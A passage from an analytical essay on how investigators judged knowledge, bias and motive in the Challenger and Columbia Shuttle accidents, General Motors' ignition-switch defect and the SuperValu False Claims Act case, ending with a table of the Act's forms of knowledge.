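Members of the Commission, for example, had used "waive" as if it meant "ignore". Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that recorded an exception to a rule after extra review and an engineering assessment. She also found that a launch constraint was meant to ensure that extra review and did not by itself stop a flight.

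Another example was the phrase "acceptable risk", which astonished the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, when he saw it on the booster charts. He accused NASA of playing Russian roulette, reasoning that it had lowered its standards a little every time it got away with a flight. But the Commission had pulled only the booster charts. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other components. She then found a document from March 1981 called "The Acceptable Risk Process". It described how some risk would remain in an experimental vehicle after engineers had done all they could, and how they had to decide before each launch whether to accept it. The phrase on a chart showed that they had gone through this procedure. Booster managers could not have invented it to excuse eroded rings, because the document was written before the first Shuttle flight.

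Vaughan then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Most of the interviewees never testified before the Commission. She obtained the risk assessments for all Shuttle launches under the Freedom of Information Act, watched videos of the hearings, and interviewed the main participants. She put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew the records well enough to ask questions the Commission had not.

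On launch after launch, engineers would find damage and treat it as a sign of danger, then analyse it and conclude that the risk was acceptable. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and when the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves drawn up the assessments that justified earlier flights. In a passage from her book quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she wrote that managers and engineers had "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on.

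She blamed the Commission's errors on haste and hindsight. It had three months, and its members searched the files by keyword, which stripped documents of their context. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the night before the launch, where Thiokol's engineers objected because of the cold. The Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify, but none of those who had favoured it. This made the dispute seem more like a conflict between bad managers and good engineers than it was.

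Some of Vaughan's corrections matter more than others. The Commission reported that Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, had called the design of the joint unacceptable in a 1977 memo. Vaughan showed that he had instead called making "no change" to the joint unacceptable. Ray later joined a team that made some of the changes he had proposed. But the Commission also found that in January 1979 he had written a memo, for his superior's signature, that called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the design "completely unacceptable". So the Commission misreported the 1977 memo but was right that Marshall's engineers had strong objections.

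She also argued that the word "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo by Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, was a bureaucratic category that more than 700 Shuttle parts shared. She was right about the category, but other sentences in the memo are hard to read as routine form-filling. Boisjoly told a Thiokol vice-president that it was his "honest and very real fear" that they might lose a flight, and he described the earlier acceptance of the joint as mistaken.

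### Production pressure and sincere bias

When Vaughan sent her draft to the people in it, Boisjoly objected most sharply. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had fought the launch, and he felt her account left no room for anyone to have acted differently. The others she had interviewed disputed only minor points. That is weak support for her account, because they would welcome one that replaced wrongdoing with honest error whether or not it was true.

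The Rogers Commission had put more weight on individual responsibility. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. A manager who knew and launched anyway risked the crew's lives deliberately, while one who should have known may have been careless or may have avoided finding out.

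Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but she argued that it worked through what people at NASA took for granted, without anyone having to calculate that a launch was worth a broken rule. Engineers learn in training and at work to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, and NASA's managers had trained as engineers too. She called this the culture of production. As evidence that NASA did not simply gamble to keep to its schedule, she pointed out that it delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. It had postponed Challenger's last flight three times and the flight before it seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay.

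Her interviews nevertheless contain good evidence of bias. The chief engineer of the booster project told her that because a redesign cost money and time, someone would have had to show that the joint was unsafe to fly. Continuing to fly needed no comparable proof. A booster manager said he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink, which was an expensive loss, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. Financial concerns determined which problem he studied, much as commercial pressure determines what an organisation remembers in the mixed case.

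For most of the decisions she examined, Vaughan's archive rules out managers having launched while knowing that a rule forbade the flight. It does not rule out sincere bias, which can occur without anyone breaking a rule or lying. Her description of the culture of production comes close to explaining how an organisation acquires that bias.

The opinions of qualified people with less at stake can help detect sincere bias about the joint. In 1979 Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers, and officials at one said that NASA seemed to be asking the ring to perform beyond its intended design. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, told Mulloy that the joint was more likely to fail than the similar one on the Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. Both were more worried than the people who had to keep the Shuttle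 flying, as one would expect if those people were biased. But two opinions are not many, and neither source had seen all of Thiokol's tests.

In the teleconference before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold was dangerous, but the participants looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever made that comparison. It would have been the best argument for the engineers who wanted to stop the launch, so their failure to make it was almost certainly an honest mistake rather than motivated reasoning.

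### Columbia and the rule against debris

The Shuttle's external tank held super-cold fuel, and a layer of foam insulation kept ice from forming on it. The orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, had heat-resistant tiles and panels so fragile that light pressure from a thumbnail could mark some of them. The original specification therefore restricted debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), one clause required a design that would not shed debris that could endanger the crew, vehicle or mission, or "adversely impact turnaround operations", meaning the work of preparing an orbiter for its next flight. Another allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank during launch, except material that wore away in the normal heating of ascent.

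The external tank shed debris on the first Shuttle flight, in 1981, despite a requirement meant to prevent it, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles afterwards. Engineers said that they would have had difficulty clearing the orbiter for launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. Foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had photographs. The orbiters kept landing safely, and NASA and contractor staff came to regard foam as a "turnaround" issue, a matter of repairing tiles between flights.

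The requirement's first clause clearly prohibited foam loss, even if it caused nothing worse than extra repairs, because the clause named harm to turnaround operations as well as danger to the crew. When NASA called foam a maintenance problem, it was therefore describing one of the ways it was violating the requirement.

The text of the rule was never lost and its purpose was always clear, so this differs from the forgetting that halted production of Fogbank. The drift was in how staff categorized each case of damage. NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that it knew and understood, could not completely eliminate, and considered unlikely to recur. Foam loss kept recurring, and Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* lists the finding that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off. Foam loss therefore did not meet NASA's own definition of an accepted risk.

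The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where a strut joined the orbiter to the tank. Before Columbia's fatal flight, the ramp had lost foam at least six times. When NASA classed such a loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, the office responsible had to resolve the problem, or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch.

| Flight | Date | Classification | How NASA dealt with it before flying again |
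|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | In-Flight Anomaly | Repaired the orbiter; the closing documents did not address why the foam came off |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | In-Flight Anomaly | Blamed gas trapped under the foam and made small vent holes |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | In-Flight Anomaly, from two offices | One office accepted the risk; the other said there was no safety issue |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | None | Nobody noticed the loss |
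| STS-62 | March 1994 | None | Nobody noticed the loss |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | An "action" to find the cause | Accepted a written argument that flying with foam loss was safe |

### The classification of the STS-112 foam

On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the ramp and gouged a hole three inches deep in the foam on a booster's attachment ring. The group that studied the launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. The board that controlled the Shuttle's requirements, chaired by the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, declined to do so. It assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after the planned return of the following flight, Columbia's last.

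NASA was then using the Shuttle to build the International Space Station, and managers were under pressure to deliver a section called Node 2 by a fixed date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this deadline encouraged them to keep flying after STS-112. The deadline also gave them a reason to prefer the less serious classification, and the Board found no earlier case in which NASA had noticed a loss of bipod foam and treated it so lightly.

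For the timing test, the fact that the decision came a month before a launch is weak evidence, because reviews of one flight always came before the next. Comparing the decision with earlier ones is more useful. NASA had noticed three bipod losses before 2002 and had classed all three as anomalies. A common rule of thumb for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which would put the chance of a lighter classification at one in five if NASA's standards had stayed the same. Suppose, purely for illustration, that managers under a pressing deadline would choose the lighter classification three times in five. It would then be three times as likely under deadline pressure as under unchanged standards, and an observer who began with even odds should put the probability that the deadline influenced the decision at 75 per cent.

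But standards had probably changed. Ten years had passed since NASA last noticed foam missing from the ramp, and in 1992 the tank project had closed its case by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers who had sincerely come to hold that view might also choose the lighter classification three times in five, even without a deadline. The ratio would then fall to one, and the timing would not be evidence for either explanation. The Board suggested that managers had become "conditioned over time" not to see foam as a danger, which could have happened without the Node 2 deadline.

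The deadline for the "action" is harder to explain as drift. By setting it after the launch of STS-113, the managers decided to fly before they knew the cause. But their readiness review did consider the foam, and it formally accepted an argument, based partly on a 1992 hazard report, that the foam was safe. The managers may also have had less to gain from avoiding the "anomaly" label than it seems. NASA had closed one of the 1992 anomalies two days before the next launch by accepting the risk, so an anomaly did not necessarily delay a launch.

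The direction test gives a more consistent result. Each time NASA noticed a loss, it closed the case or postponed the answer in a way that let the next flight go ahead. One office called the 1992 loss a risk and another denied that it was a safety issue, but either answer allowed a launch. The rejected recommendation is also informative because it came from people whose job was to study film, not to meet a launch date. If honest confusion were the whole explanation, it would probably have stopped a flight at least once.

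The Board examined foam because foam destroyed Columbia, and selecting cases this way weakens the direction test. Across the whole programme, NASA sometimes resolved doubts against itself. It made the O-ring joint's rating more severe in 1982, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint without being ordered to, and launches often slipped. But strict labels had little effect in either O-ring case. The Shuttle flew on a waiver despite the more severe rating, and six flights took off while the constraint was in force. A fair count would cover all of the Shuttle's components and record both the label NASA chose and what it did afterwards. Neither accident investigation had a reason to compile one.

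### What the records settled

Written procedures were the strongest evidence in people's defence. They showed that signing a waiver did not break a rule, and the age of the 1981 document showed that booster managers had not coined "acceptable risk" to protect themselves. But procedures cannot show whether the people who followed them weighed the evidence fairly. Vaughan found the same phrase in every component's charts, which means that the booster team was not unusual, but this is equally consistent with a whole programme that leaned towards flying.

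Measurements and dated charts established what people knew and when, and showed that some later testimony was too favorable to NASA. Mulloy told the Commission that the O-rings had a safety margin of about two and a half. An investigator reminded him that the readiness reviews had relied on a possible erosion of 0.090 inches, when a ring could survive 0.095, and he agreed. He may have been thinking of later tests, which did show a larger margin, or he may have remembered the figures as better than they were, as the store managers did with their rankings.

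Physical evidence can also mislead if nobody checks how it was collected. Five of the seven known bipod foam losses, including the fatal one, happened on Columbia, and the Board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend. But photographs showed the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and on only 14 of Discovery's 30, so the Board concluded that the cluster was probably due to which missions had photographs of the ramp. An outside critic who had only the list of losses would have had good reason to keep suspecting NASA.

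Even sworn testimony could not settle motive on its own. Two officials said that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver for the O-ring joint so that the next flight could go ahead. The man who signed it denied that the waiver was connected to the flight. The date fits both accounts, because an honest official would also have needed to sign before the flight, and no document from the time records his reasons.

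The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, adopts the normalization of deviance as its explanation. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, so its agreement with her book is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be. Her 1996 prediction of another accident does carry weight. She warned then that money was tight again and that few of the senior officials who had lived through Challenger were still at NASA, and she thought replacing people would not help while their successors faced the same pressures.

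The gaps in the files are hardest to interpret. Investigators never found a reply to the January 1979 memo objecting to the joint, and could not tell whether anyone had answered it in person. The logs and minutes from STS-112 record no discussion of the foam that hit the booster. Managers may not have discussed it because they no longer thought it mattered, or they may have discussed it where no one took minutes. Although the Board could demand every document and question every participant, it explained the managers' rejection of the anomaly only tentatively, with the words "it seems".

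## General Motors and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars, eventually about 2.6 million of them, because their ignition switches could slip out of position on the road and disable the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where this may have happened, while DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reports 124 deaths linked to the defect. The engineer who approved the most important change to the switch said he did not remember it, whereas NASA's managers could mostly say what they had decided about the O-rings and why.

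Two inquiries opened GM's records. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. Federal prosecutors ran their own investigation, which ended in 2015 with a settlement and a statement of facts that GM accepted as true.

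### A matter of convenience

A spring and a small plunger inside the switch held the key in the Run position. If the key slipped to Accessory or Off, the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fired the airbags shut down. According to the statement of facts accompanying the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of Run. Early versions repeatedly failed to meet this requirement in tests in 2001 and early 2002.

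The statement identifies people only by job, but press accounts of Valukas's report name the engineer in charge of the switch as Ray DeGiorgio. When the supplier, Delphi, warned that fixing the turning force could cause delays, add cost and create problems with other components, he replied that he was tired of "the switch from hell" and told Delphi to carry on. He explained in testimony that he feared mechanical changes would harm the switch's electrical performance, according to the Associated Press article *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (Toledo Blade, 2014). GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and later into the Chevrolet Cobalt and other models.

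Drivers soon complained that their cars were shutting off. Federal law required GM to report any defect "related to motor vehicle safety" to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, which in practice meant a recall. The law defines safety in terms of "unreasonable risk", so someone at GM had to judge whether the shut-offs posed one. GM's engineers decided that the shut-offs were a matter of "customer convenience" rather than safety, according to Valukas's report, as quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

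Because of this classification, GM did not have to recall the cars and could weigh any repair against its cost. In March 2005 engineers closed their first inquiry without action because no solution was "an acceptable business case". *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) found that a presentation that month had listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. A later GM presentation, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2014) published, put the cost of repairing cars already on the road at $14.2 million for key inserts or $37.7 million for new switches.

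*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014), a summary for the Senate, attributes this focus on cost to ignorance. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory would disable the airbags, so they did not think they were trading safety against cost. But they knew that the car could stall in motion and lose its power steering and power brakes. Ignorance about the airbags cannot explain why they thought such a stall was safe.

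The evidence on that narrower question is mixed. NHTSA agreed in 2005 that stalls were not necessarily safety defects. But the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that losing steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and wanted a remedy regardless of cost. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) points out that GM had lost a court case on a similar question in 1976, when a judge listed a car that stops running among the obvious hazards of a defect. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. It did not reconsider the ignition switch, which also caused that loss, along with other failures.

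One internal decision shows that somebody at GM expected the regulator to disagree. In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice that described the problem as a stall. When GM replaced the notice with a formal bulletin later that year, a senior manager in its safety investigation group had the word "stall" left out. The US Department of Justice statement says he did this to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would naturally use the word. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin. The manager may still have sincerely believed the cars were safe, since people who think they are right also avoid arguments with regulators. But the omission is strong evidence that he did not want anyone outside GM to test that belief. Only about 430 customers received the key insert the bulletin recommended.

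### The change that DeGiorgio did not remember

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new switch with a longer plunger for future cars. GM practice called for a new part number, but he kept the old one, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. McSwain Engineering (2014), a firm working for people suing GM, found that turning the key out of Run took about 9 newton-centimetres of torque in a 2005 switch and about 18 in a new replacement.

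When colleagues asked DeGiorgio in 2009 and later whether the switch had changed, he said it had not. In a sworn deposition on 29 April 2013, a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a 2005 Cobalt, asked him whether he had ever approved a redesign. "I don't recall ever authorizing such a change," he answered, according to The Vindicator's *Did GM engineer lie about fixing defective switch?*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *GM engineer OKd switches below standards, papers say* (2014) reported that he also said in the deposition that GM "certainly did not approve a detent plunger design change" for the 2006 replacements. GM later gave Congress a document showing that he had signed off on a change on 26 April 2006.

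DeGiorgio says he forgot. Fox Business' *GM Engineer Questioned on Capitol Hill* reports that he told congressional investigators the change had been seven years old and one of several upgrades made at the time. After GM dismissed him, he told the New York Times, "I did my job. I didn't lie, cheat or steal," according to Gardner Web's *GM Ignition-Switch Engineer Denies Wrongdoing*.

The signature proves that he approved the change in 2006, but not what he remembered in 2013. The seven-year gap makes his 2013 answer easier to believe, but he had given a similar answer in 2009, only three years after signing. He also said that GM "certainly" had not approved the change, which is a stronger claim than a lack of memory could justify. He may have inferred this from procedure, because he also testified that GM's engineering side would have picked up such a change. If so, he was relying on a system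 that his own decision about the part number had weakened.

Other details are about equally likely whether he forgot or lied. According to a summary of Valukas's report on GM Authority, a website for GM enthusiasts, the work order for the new switch described an electrical repair for cars that would not start in the cold, but did not mention the new spring and plunger. An engineer who wanted to hide the mechanical change would leave it out, but one who saw the electrical repair as the main job might well forget it.

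DeGiorgio's conduct after the deposition counts somewhat in his favour. The lawyer had shown him X-ray photographs in which the plungers had different lengths. The next day he took apart two switches and saw the difference. He has acknowledged that he then realised he must have been responsible, and he says he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to let the legal department handle it. Someone who already knew what was inside the switches had less reason to open them, although he might have wanted to see how much the photographs had revealed. The memory experiments suggest another possibility, that he had sincerely forgotten a fact that reflected badly on his original approval of the switch.

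Lawyers suing GM treated the unchanged part number as evidence of a cover-up, and Valukas's report, quoted in Fortune (2014), called it a "deliberate decision". How much it reveals about DeGiorgio's motive depends on how often GM engineers left numbers unchanged when they had nothing to hide. Suppose an engineer hiding a change would keep the old number nine times in ten. If honest engineers did so for one comparable change in a hundred, an engineer hiding a change would be 90 times as likely as an honest one to keep the number. If they did so for one in three, he would be only 2.7 times as likely. A GM executive told WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain* that Valukas examined no other part-number changes, so nobody outside GM knows which figure is closer.

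GM's records also show that other engineers knew of the change at the time, so if it was a secret, it was poorly kept. In March 2007, someone working on another problem with the Ion noted that DeGiorgio had increased the plunger force in April 2006.

### The link that investigators missed

The case for real ignorance is stronger for the airbags. Some GM employees had understood by 2001 that the airbag module would shut down when the key left Run. But internal documents show that the engineers who considered the stalls were not thinking about this, and neither the group that examined cars already on the road nor the officials who reviewed its work in 2005 seem to have connected the stalls to the airbags.

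GM also received evidence from outside the company. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer reported that the ignition switch appeared to have been in Accessory, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April 2007 and cited GM's own bulletin about the switch. GM had the police report in its files that year, but no engineer investigating the airbags reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

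NHTSA is a rough comparison for GM, because it had no cars to sell. A September 2014 congressional staff report, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014), found that the agency had enough information in 2007 to identify a possible defect. The agency also failed to explore the link between the switch and the airbags, which appeared in the police report and in a crash investigation it had commissioned. GM's failure to see the link is therefore weaker evidence of motive. The comparison is imperfect because GM had designed the car and had the wiring records, complaints and crash data in one company.

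GM engineers found the probable cause of the airbag failures quickly once they looked in the right place. In March 2012 they visited a salvage yard to test a theory about an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. The group measured the force with fish scales from a bait and tackle shop. One engineer then searched GM's records, found the customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and reported the next day that the switch was probably to blame. GM had been tracking the airbag failures since 2007, and by early 2011 some of its lawyers and engineers had linked several of them to an unexplained "anomaly" in the ignition switch. The lawyers pressed for an investigation that July, but the investigator had done little by March 2012. According to the statement of facts, nobody at GM had traced the anomaly to the low turning force when the lawyers raised it. The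 slow investigation suggests a lack of urgency, but it does not prove that anyone was avoiding the answer.

### Memory, files and action

Establishing what GM knew requires separate evidence for what individuals remembered, what the company's files contained, and what the organisation acted on. The dates for the three differ by years.

| Fact | Recorded inside GM | Airbag investigators learned it | What GM did in the meantime |
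|---|---|---|---|
| The switch was below specification | 2001 | May 2012 | Closed a 2004 complaint on the ground that the part "met requirements" |
| Leaving Run disabled the airbags | By 2001 | By 2011 | Ended its 2005 review of the stalls without a recall |
| DeGiorgio had changed the switch | April 2006 | After April 2013 | Denied any relevant change in the Melton lawsuit |

Unlike the makers of Fogbank, who had never written down the impurity they depended on, GM's staff had recorded most of what the investigators later needed. Those records do not prove that the people making decisions had read them, but an engineer's honest ignorance does not show that the company lacked the information or had made a reasonable effort to find it. If forgetting had been GM's only problem, opening the right file could have solved it. Instead, the investigators asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed,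 and his answer misled them, although the note from March 2007 would have corrected it. Whether he forgot or lied, GM had relied on his account instead of its records.

Motive can also affect testimony, records and action separately. A witness may pretend to forget, and a manager may word a document so that others will not find it, as the bulletin that omitted the word "stall" shows. An organisation may also know what its files contain and not act, as GM did after the spring of 2012.

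### The delay after the cause was known

A more thorough study in May 2012 confirmed that most of the tested cars from model years 2003 to 2007 had switches below specification. According to the statement of facts, certain GM staff, including the company's safety director and one of its lawyers, knew by then that the defect was dangerous. Yet nobody put the switch into the formal recall process until November 2013. In 2005, when the same group believed the stalls were harmless, it had promptly presented them at the first stage of that process.

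Ignorance had been the best excuse for the decisions of 2005. GM no longer had that excuse, but the delay continued. In April 2012, the manager who had removed "stall" from the bulletin wrote to colleagues that he had "not heard of" complaints about easily turned keys since 2005, though he had received the findings from the salvage yard less than a month earlier. The statement calls his claim inexplicable. He may have forgotten, but that is much harder to believe after a few weeks than after seven years.

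Some of the delay had an honest reason. The investigators wanted to know why newer cars were unaffected, so that they could recall the right ones, and DeGiorgio had made this harder to work out by keeping the old part number. But according to the statement, certain staff also wanted an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a complete explanation for NHTSA and the public. The investigators largely had their answer after DeGiorgio's deposition in April 2013, yet GM took more than nine months after that to announce a recall. During the delay, GM told NHTSA in October 2012 that its recall process was prompt and methodical, and its dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch under a GM safety certificate.

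In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged it with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, then deferred the case for three years on condition that GM kept to the agreement. Breaking the five-day reporting rule is not itself a crime, so the charges had to be based on concealment. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect and misleading consumers, and it may not contradict the agreed facts. The admissions establish what staff knew from 2012, but the charges do not cover the engineers' decisions in 2005 or DeGiorgio's in 2006, and the agreement includes no statement that he lied.

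### An inquiry that the company commissioned

The Valukas report came out in June 2014, 15 months before the settlement. GM said it revealed no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. This finding does not contradict the engineers' talk of a "business case", since people who think a fault is merely annoying are not knowingly trading away safety. But it does not rule out sincere bias.

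Valukas found it just as hard to assign responsibility. The switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not identify a decision-maker. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) notes that his report cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, and the general counsel, and GM dismissed 15 employees. Jotwell recounts that Barra later described to Congress the "GM nod", in which everybody in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody carries out. In such an organisation, a failure to act can persist without anyone choosing it, which makes motive harder to prove.

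The Center for Auto Safety called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash". It complained that Valukas had not investigated who chose the weaker switch in 2001, when a safer design with a longer plunger already existed. At a June 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette said the report did not fully explain why GM had not considered stalling a safety issue. The subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, thought staff had been "either incompetent or intentionally indifferent" and wanted to know whether GM's lawyers had withheld information in earlier lawsuits.

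The critics have a point about the firm's independence. Insurance Journal (2014) described Jenner & Block as GM's outside counsel, and Valukas and two colleagues represented GM when it settled with prosecutors the following year. The firm still reported facts that damaged its client. The prosecutors praised GM's internal investigation as "swift and robust", and the statement of facts supports much of the investigation's chronology. The firm's conclusions about motive deserve less weight, because they depend on which witnesses it believed and GM had much to gain from a finding of incompetence.

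Valukas told the Senate that government officials, and perhaps judges and juries, would have to assess the witnesses' credibility. But JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported that prosecutors would charge no individual employees under the deal, so no criminal jury would decide whether DeGiorgio had really forgotten.

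## SuperValu and the meaning of an ambiguous pricing rule

In March 2025 a civil jury in Illinois decided what SuperValu, an American grocery company with more than 800 pharmacies, had known when it applied an unclear rule. No jury decided what GM's engineer remembered. For ten years SuperValu had reported "usual" drug prices to government health programmes that a court later held were too high. Part of its defence was that nobody had defined "usual". Before the verdict, the US Supreme Court had ruled that an unclear rule does not by itself excuse a company that understood it.

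Under the False Claims Act, people and companies that "knowingly" make false requests for federal money can be held liable. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, as the whistleblowers Tracy Schutte and Michael Yarberry did against SuperValu in 2011.

### Which price was the usual one

Medicaid covers medical care for people with low incomes, and Medicare covers people who are 65 or older or disabled. Federal regulations cap what Medicaid pays for certain drugs at the lower of two amounts, one of which is the pharmacy's "usual and customary" charge to the general public. Medicare buys drugs through private insurance plans, and many of the contracts pharmacies signed with those plans or their middlemen had the same cap.

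The rule was easy to apply while a pharmacy charged all its uninsured customers the same price. In 2006, Walmart began selling 30-day supplies of many drugs for $4 (*United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.*, 2023). SuperValu and another chain, Safeway, responded by matching a competitor's price for any customer who asked. SuperValu later applied the lower price automatically to that customer's refills, and Safeway also gave discounts to people who filled in a short membership form. Both companies kept reporting their higher retail prices as usual and customary.

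The phrase could now refer to the sticker price, the price that most uninsured customers paid, or the price that any of them could get by asking. Matched prices made up 26.6 per cent of SuperValu's cash drug sales between 2006 and 2016, which supports the sticker-price reading. But in 2012 they made up most cash sales of 44 of its 50 top-selling drugs. According to the whistleblowers' evidence, Safeway charged $10 in 94 per cent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108.

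Judge St. Eve (2021), in *Michael Yarberry v. Supervalu Incorporated*, found that some of the contracts counted discount programmes towards the usual price, some exempted particular kinds of discount, and others did not mention discounts. None expressly covered price matching, although Medco, one of the middlemen, included a "competitor's matched price" in its manual for 2007–2008.

In 2016 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled in a case against Kmart that a discount price could be the usual price if the discount was open to the public. About 89 per cent of Kmart's cash customers had received the discount. The share at SuperValu was far lower, but the trial court in its case ruled in 2019 that the matched prices were the usual ones, because any cash customer could have asked for them. This meant that SuperValu's claims had been false, and the remaining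 dispute was mainly about what the company had known.

### The defence that a reasonable person could have agreed

The trial court then ruled for SuperValu on the question of knowledge without deciding what its executives had believed. It held that SuperValu's reading was wrong but reasonable, since several other courts had accepted it or considered the phrase open to interpretation, and that no authoritative guidance had warned against it before the Kmart ruling. Safeway won on the same ground in *Proctor v. Safeway Inc* (2020), where it argued that nobody with authority had defined the usual price for discount programmes while its own were running. The Kmart ruling came almost a year after they ended.

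The Seventh Circuit upheld the SuperValu ruling in 2021 in a split decision written by Judge St. Eve, and later did the same in the Safeway case. The court took its test from *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr*, a 2007 Supreme Court case about credit reports. A federal law required companies to notify consumers when a credit report led to an "increase" in what they paid for insurance. Safeco had quoted new customers higher rates because of their credit scores without notifying them, on the theory that only an existing price can increase. The Supreme Court rejected that reading but held that Safeco had not been reckless, because the reading had some foundation in the text and neither an appeals court nor the regulator had ruled it out.

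The Seventh Circuit turned this into a two-step test for false claims. Judges would first ask whether any reasonable person could have read the rule in a way that allowed the company's conduct, and whether authoritative guidance had ruled out that reading. If the reading passed both checks, the company won, even if nobody there had held it at the time. Judges would consider what the company had believed only if the reading failed.

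This approach had some justification, because the penalties for false claims are severe and a company should not pay them for guessing wrongly about a badly written rule. The law firm Jones Day (2021) also valued the test because defendants could use it to end lawsuits early. But Safeco had acted on the reading it defended, whereas the Seventh Circuit's version also protected a company that had understood the rule correctly and found a plausible misreading after someone sued. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Supreme Court Rejects Post Hoc “Objective Reasonableness” Standard*, a comment by a group that supports whistleblowers, defence lawyers commonly argued in those years that a sufficiently unclear rule protected their clients even if evidence showed the clients had known they were doing wrong.

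### What the company believed at the time

On 1 June 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both rulings. It held that a company is judged by what it knew and believed when it submitted its claims, so an interpretation that it neither held nor had reason to hold at that time cannot excuse it. The companies might have been excused if they had honestly misread "usual and customary", but the Seventh Circuit was wrong to excuse them on the grounds that other people might have honestly misread it.

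The companies argued that they could not have "known" what an ambiguous phrase meant and could at most have guessed correctly. Justice Clarence Thomas answered with a hypothetical road sign in his opinion, which government lawyers attached to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) in another case. The sign reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver who sees only the sign may have no idea what speed it allows. But if a police officer told him that morning that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, and all the cars around him were doing 48, he could hardly argue when the same officer later stopped him that somebody else might have thought the sign allowed 80.

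The False Claims Act recognises three forms of knowledge. Actual knowledge means being aware that the claim is false. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that it is false and intentionally avoiding finding out. Reckless disregard means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and submitting the claim anyway. The table compares these with two states of mind that the Act excuses or probably excuses, and gives an invented example of each involving a test required by a safety framework.

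| State of mind | Knowledge under the Act? | Example from a dispute over a safety provision |
|---|---|---|
| Aware that the claim is false | Yes: actual knowledge | Staff know that the provision requires the test but say it does not |
| Aware of the risk and avoids finding out | Yes: deliberate ignorance | Staff suspect that it requires the test and avoid asking the drafter |
| Aware of an unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | Yes: reckless disregard | Staff suspect that it requires the test and announce compliance anyway |
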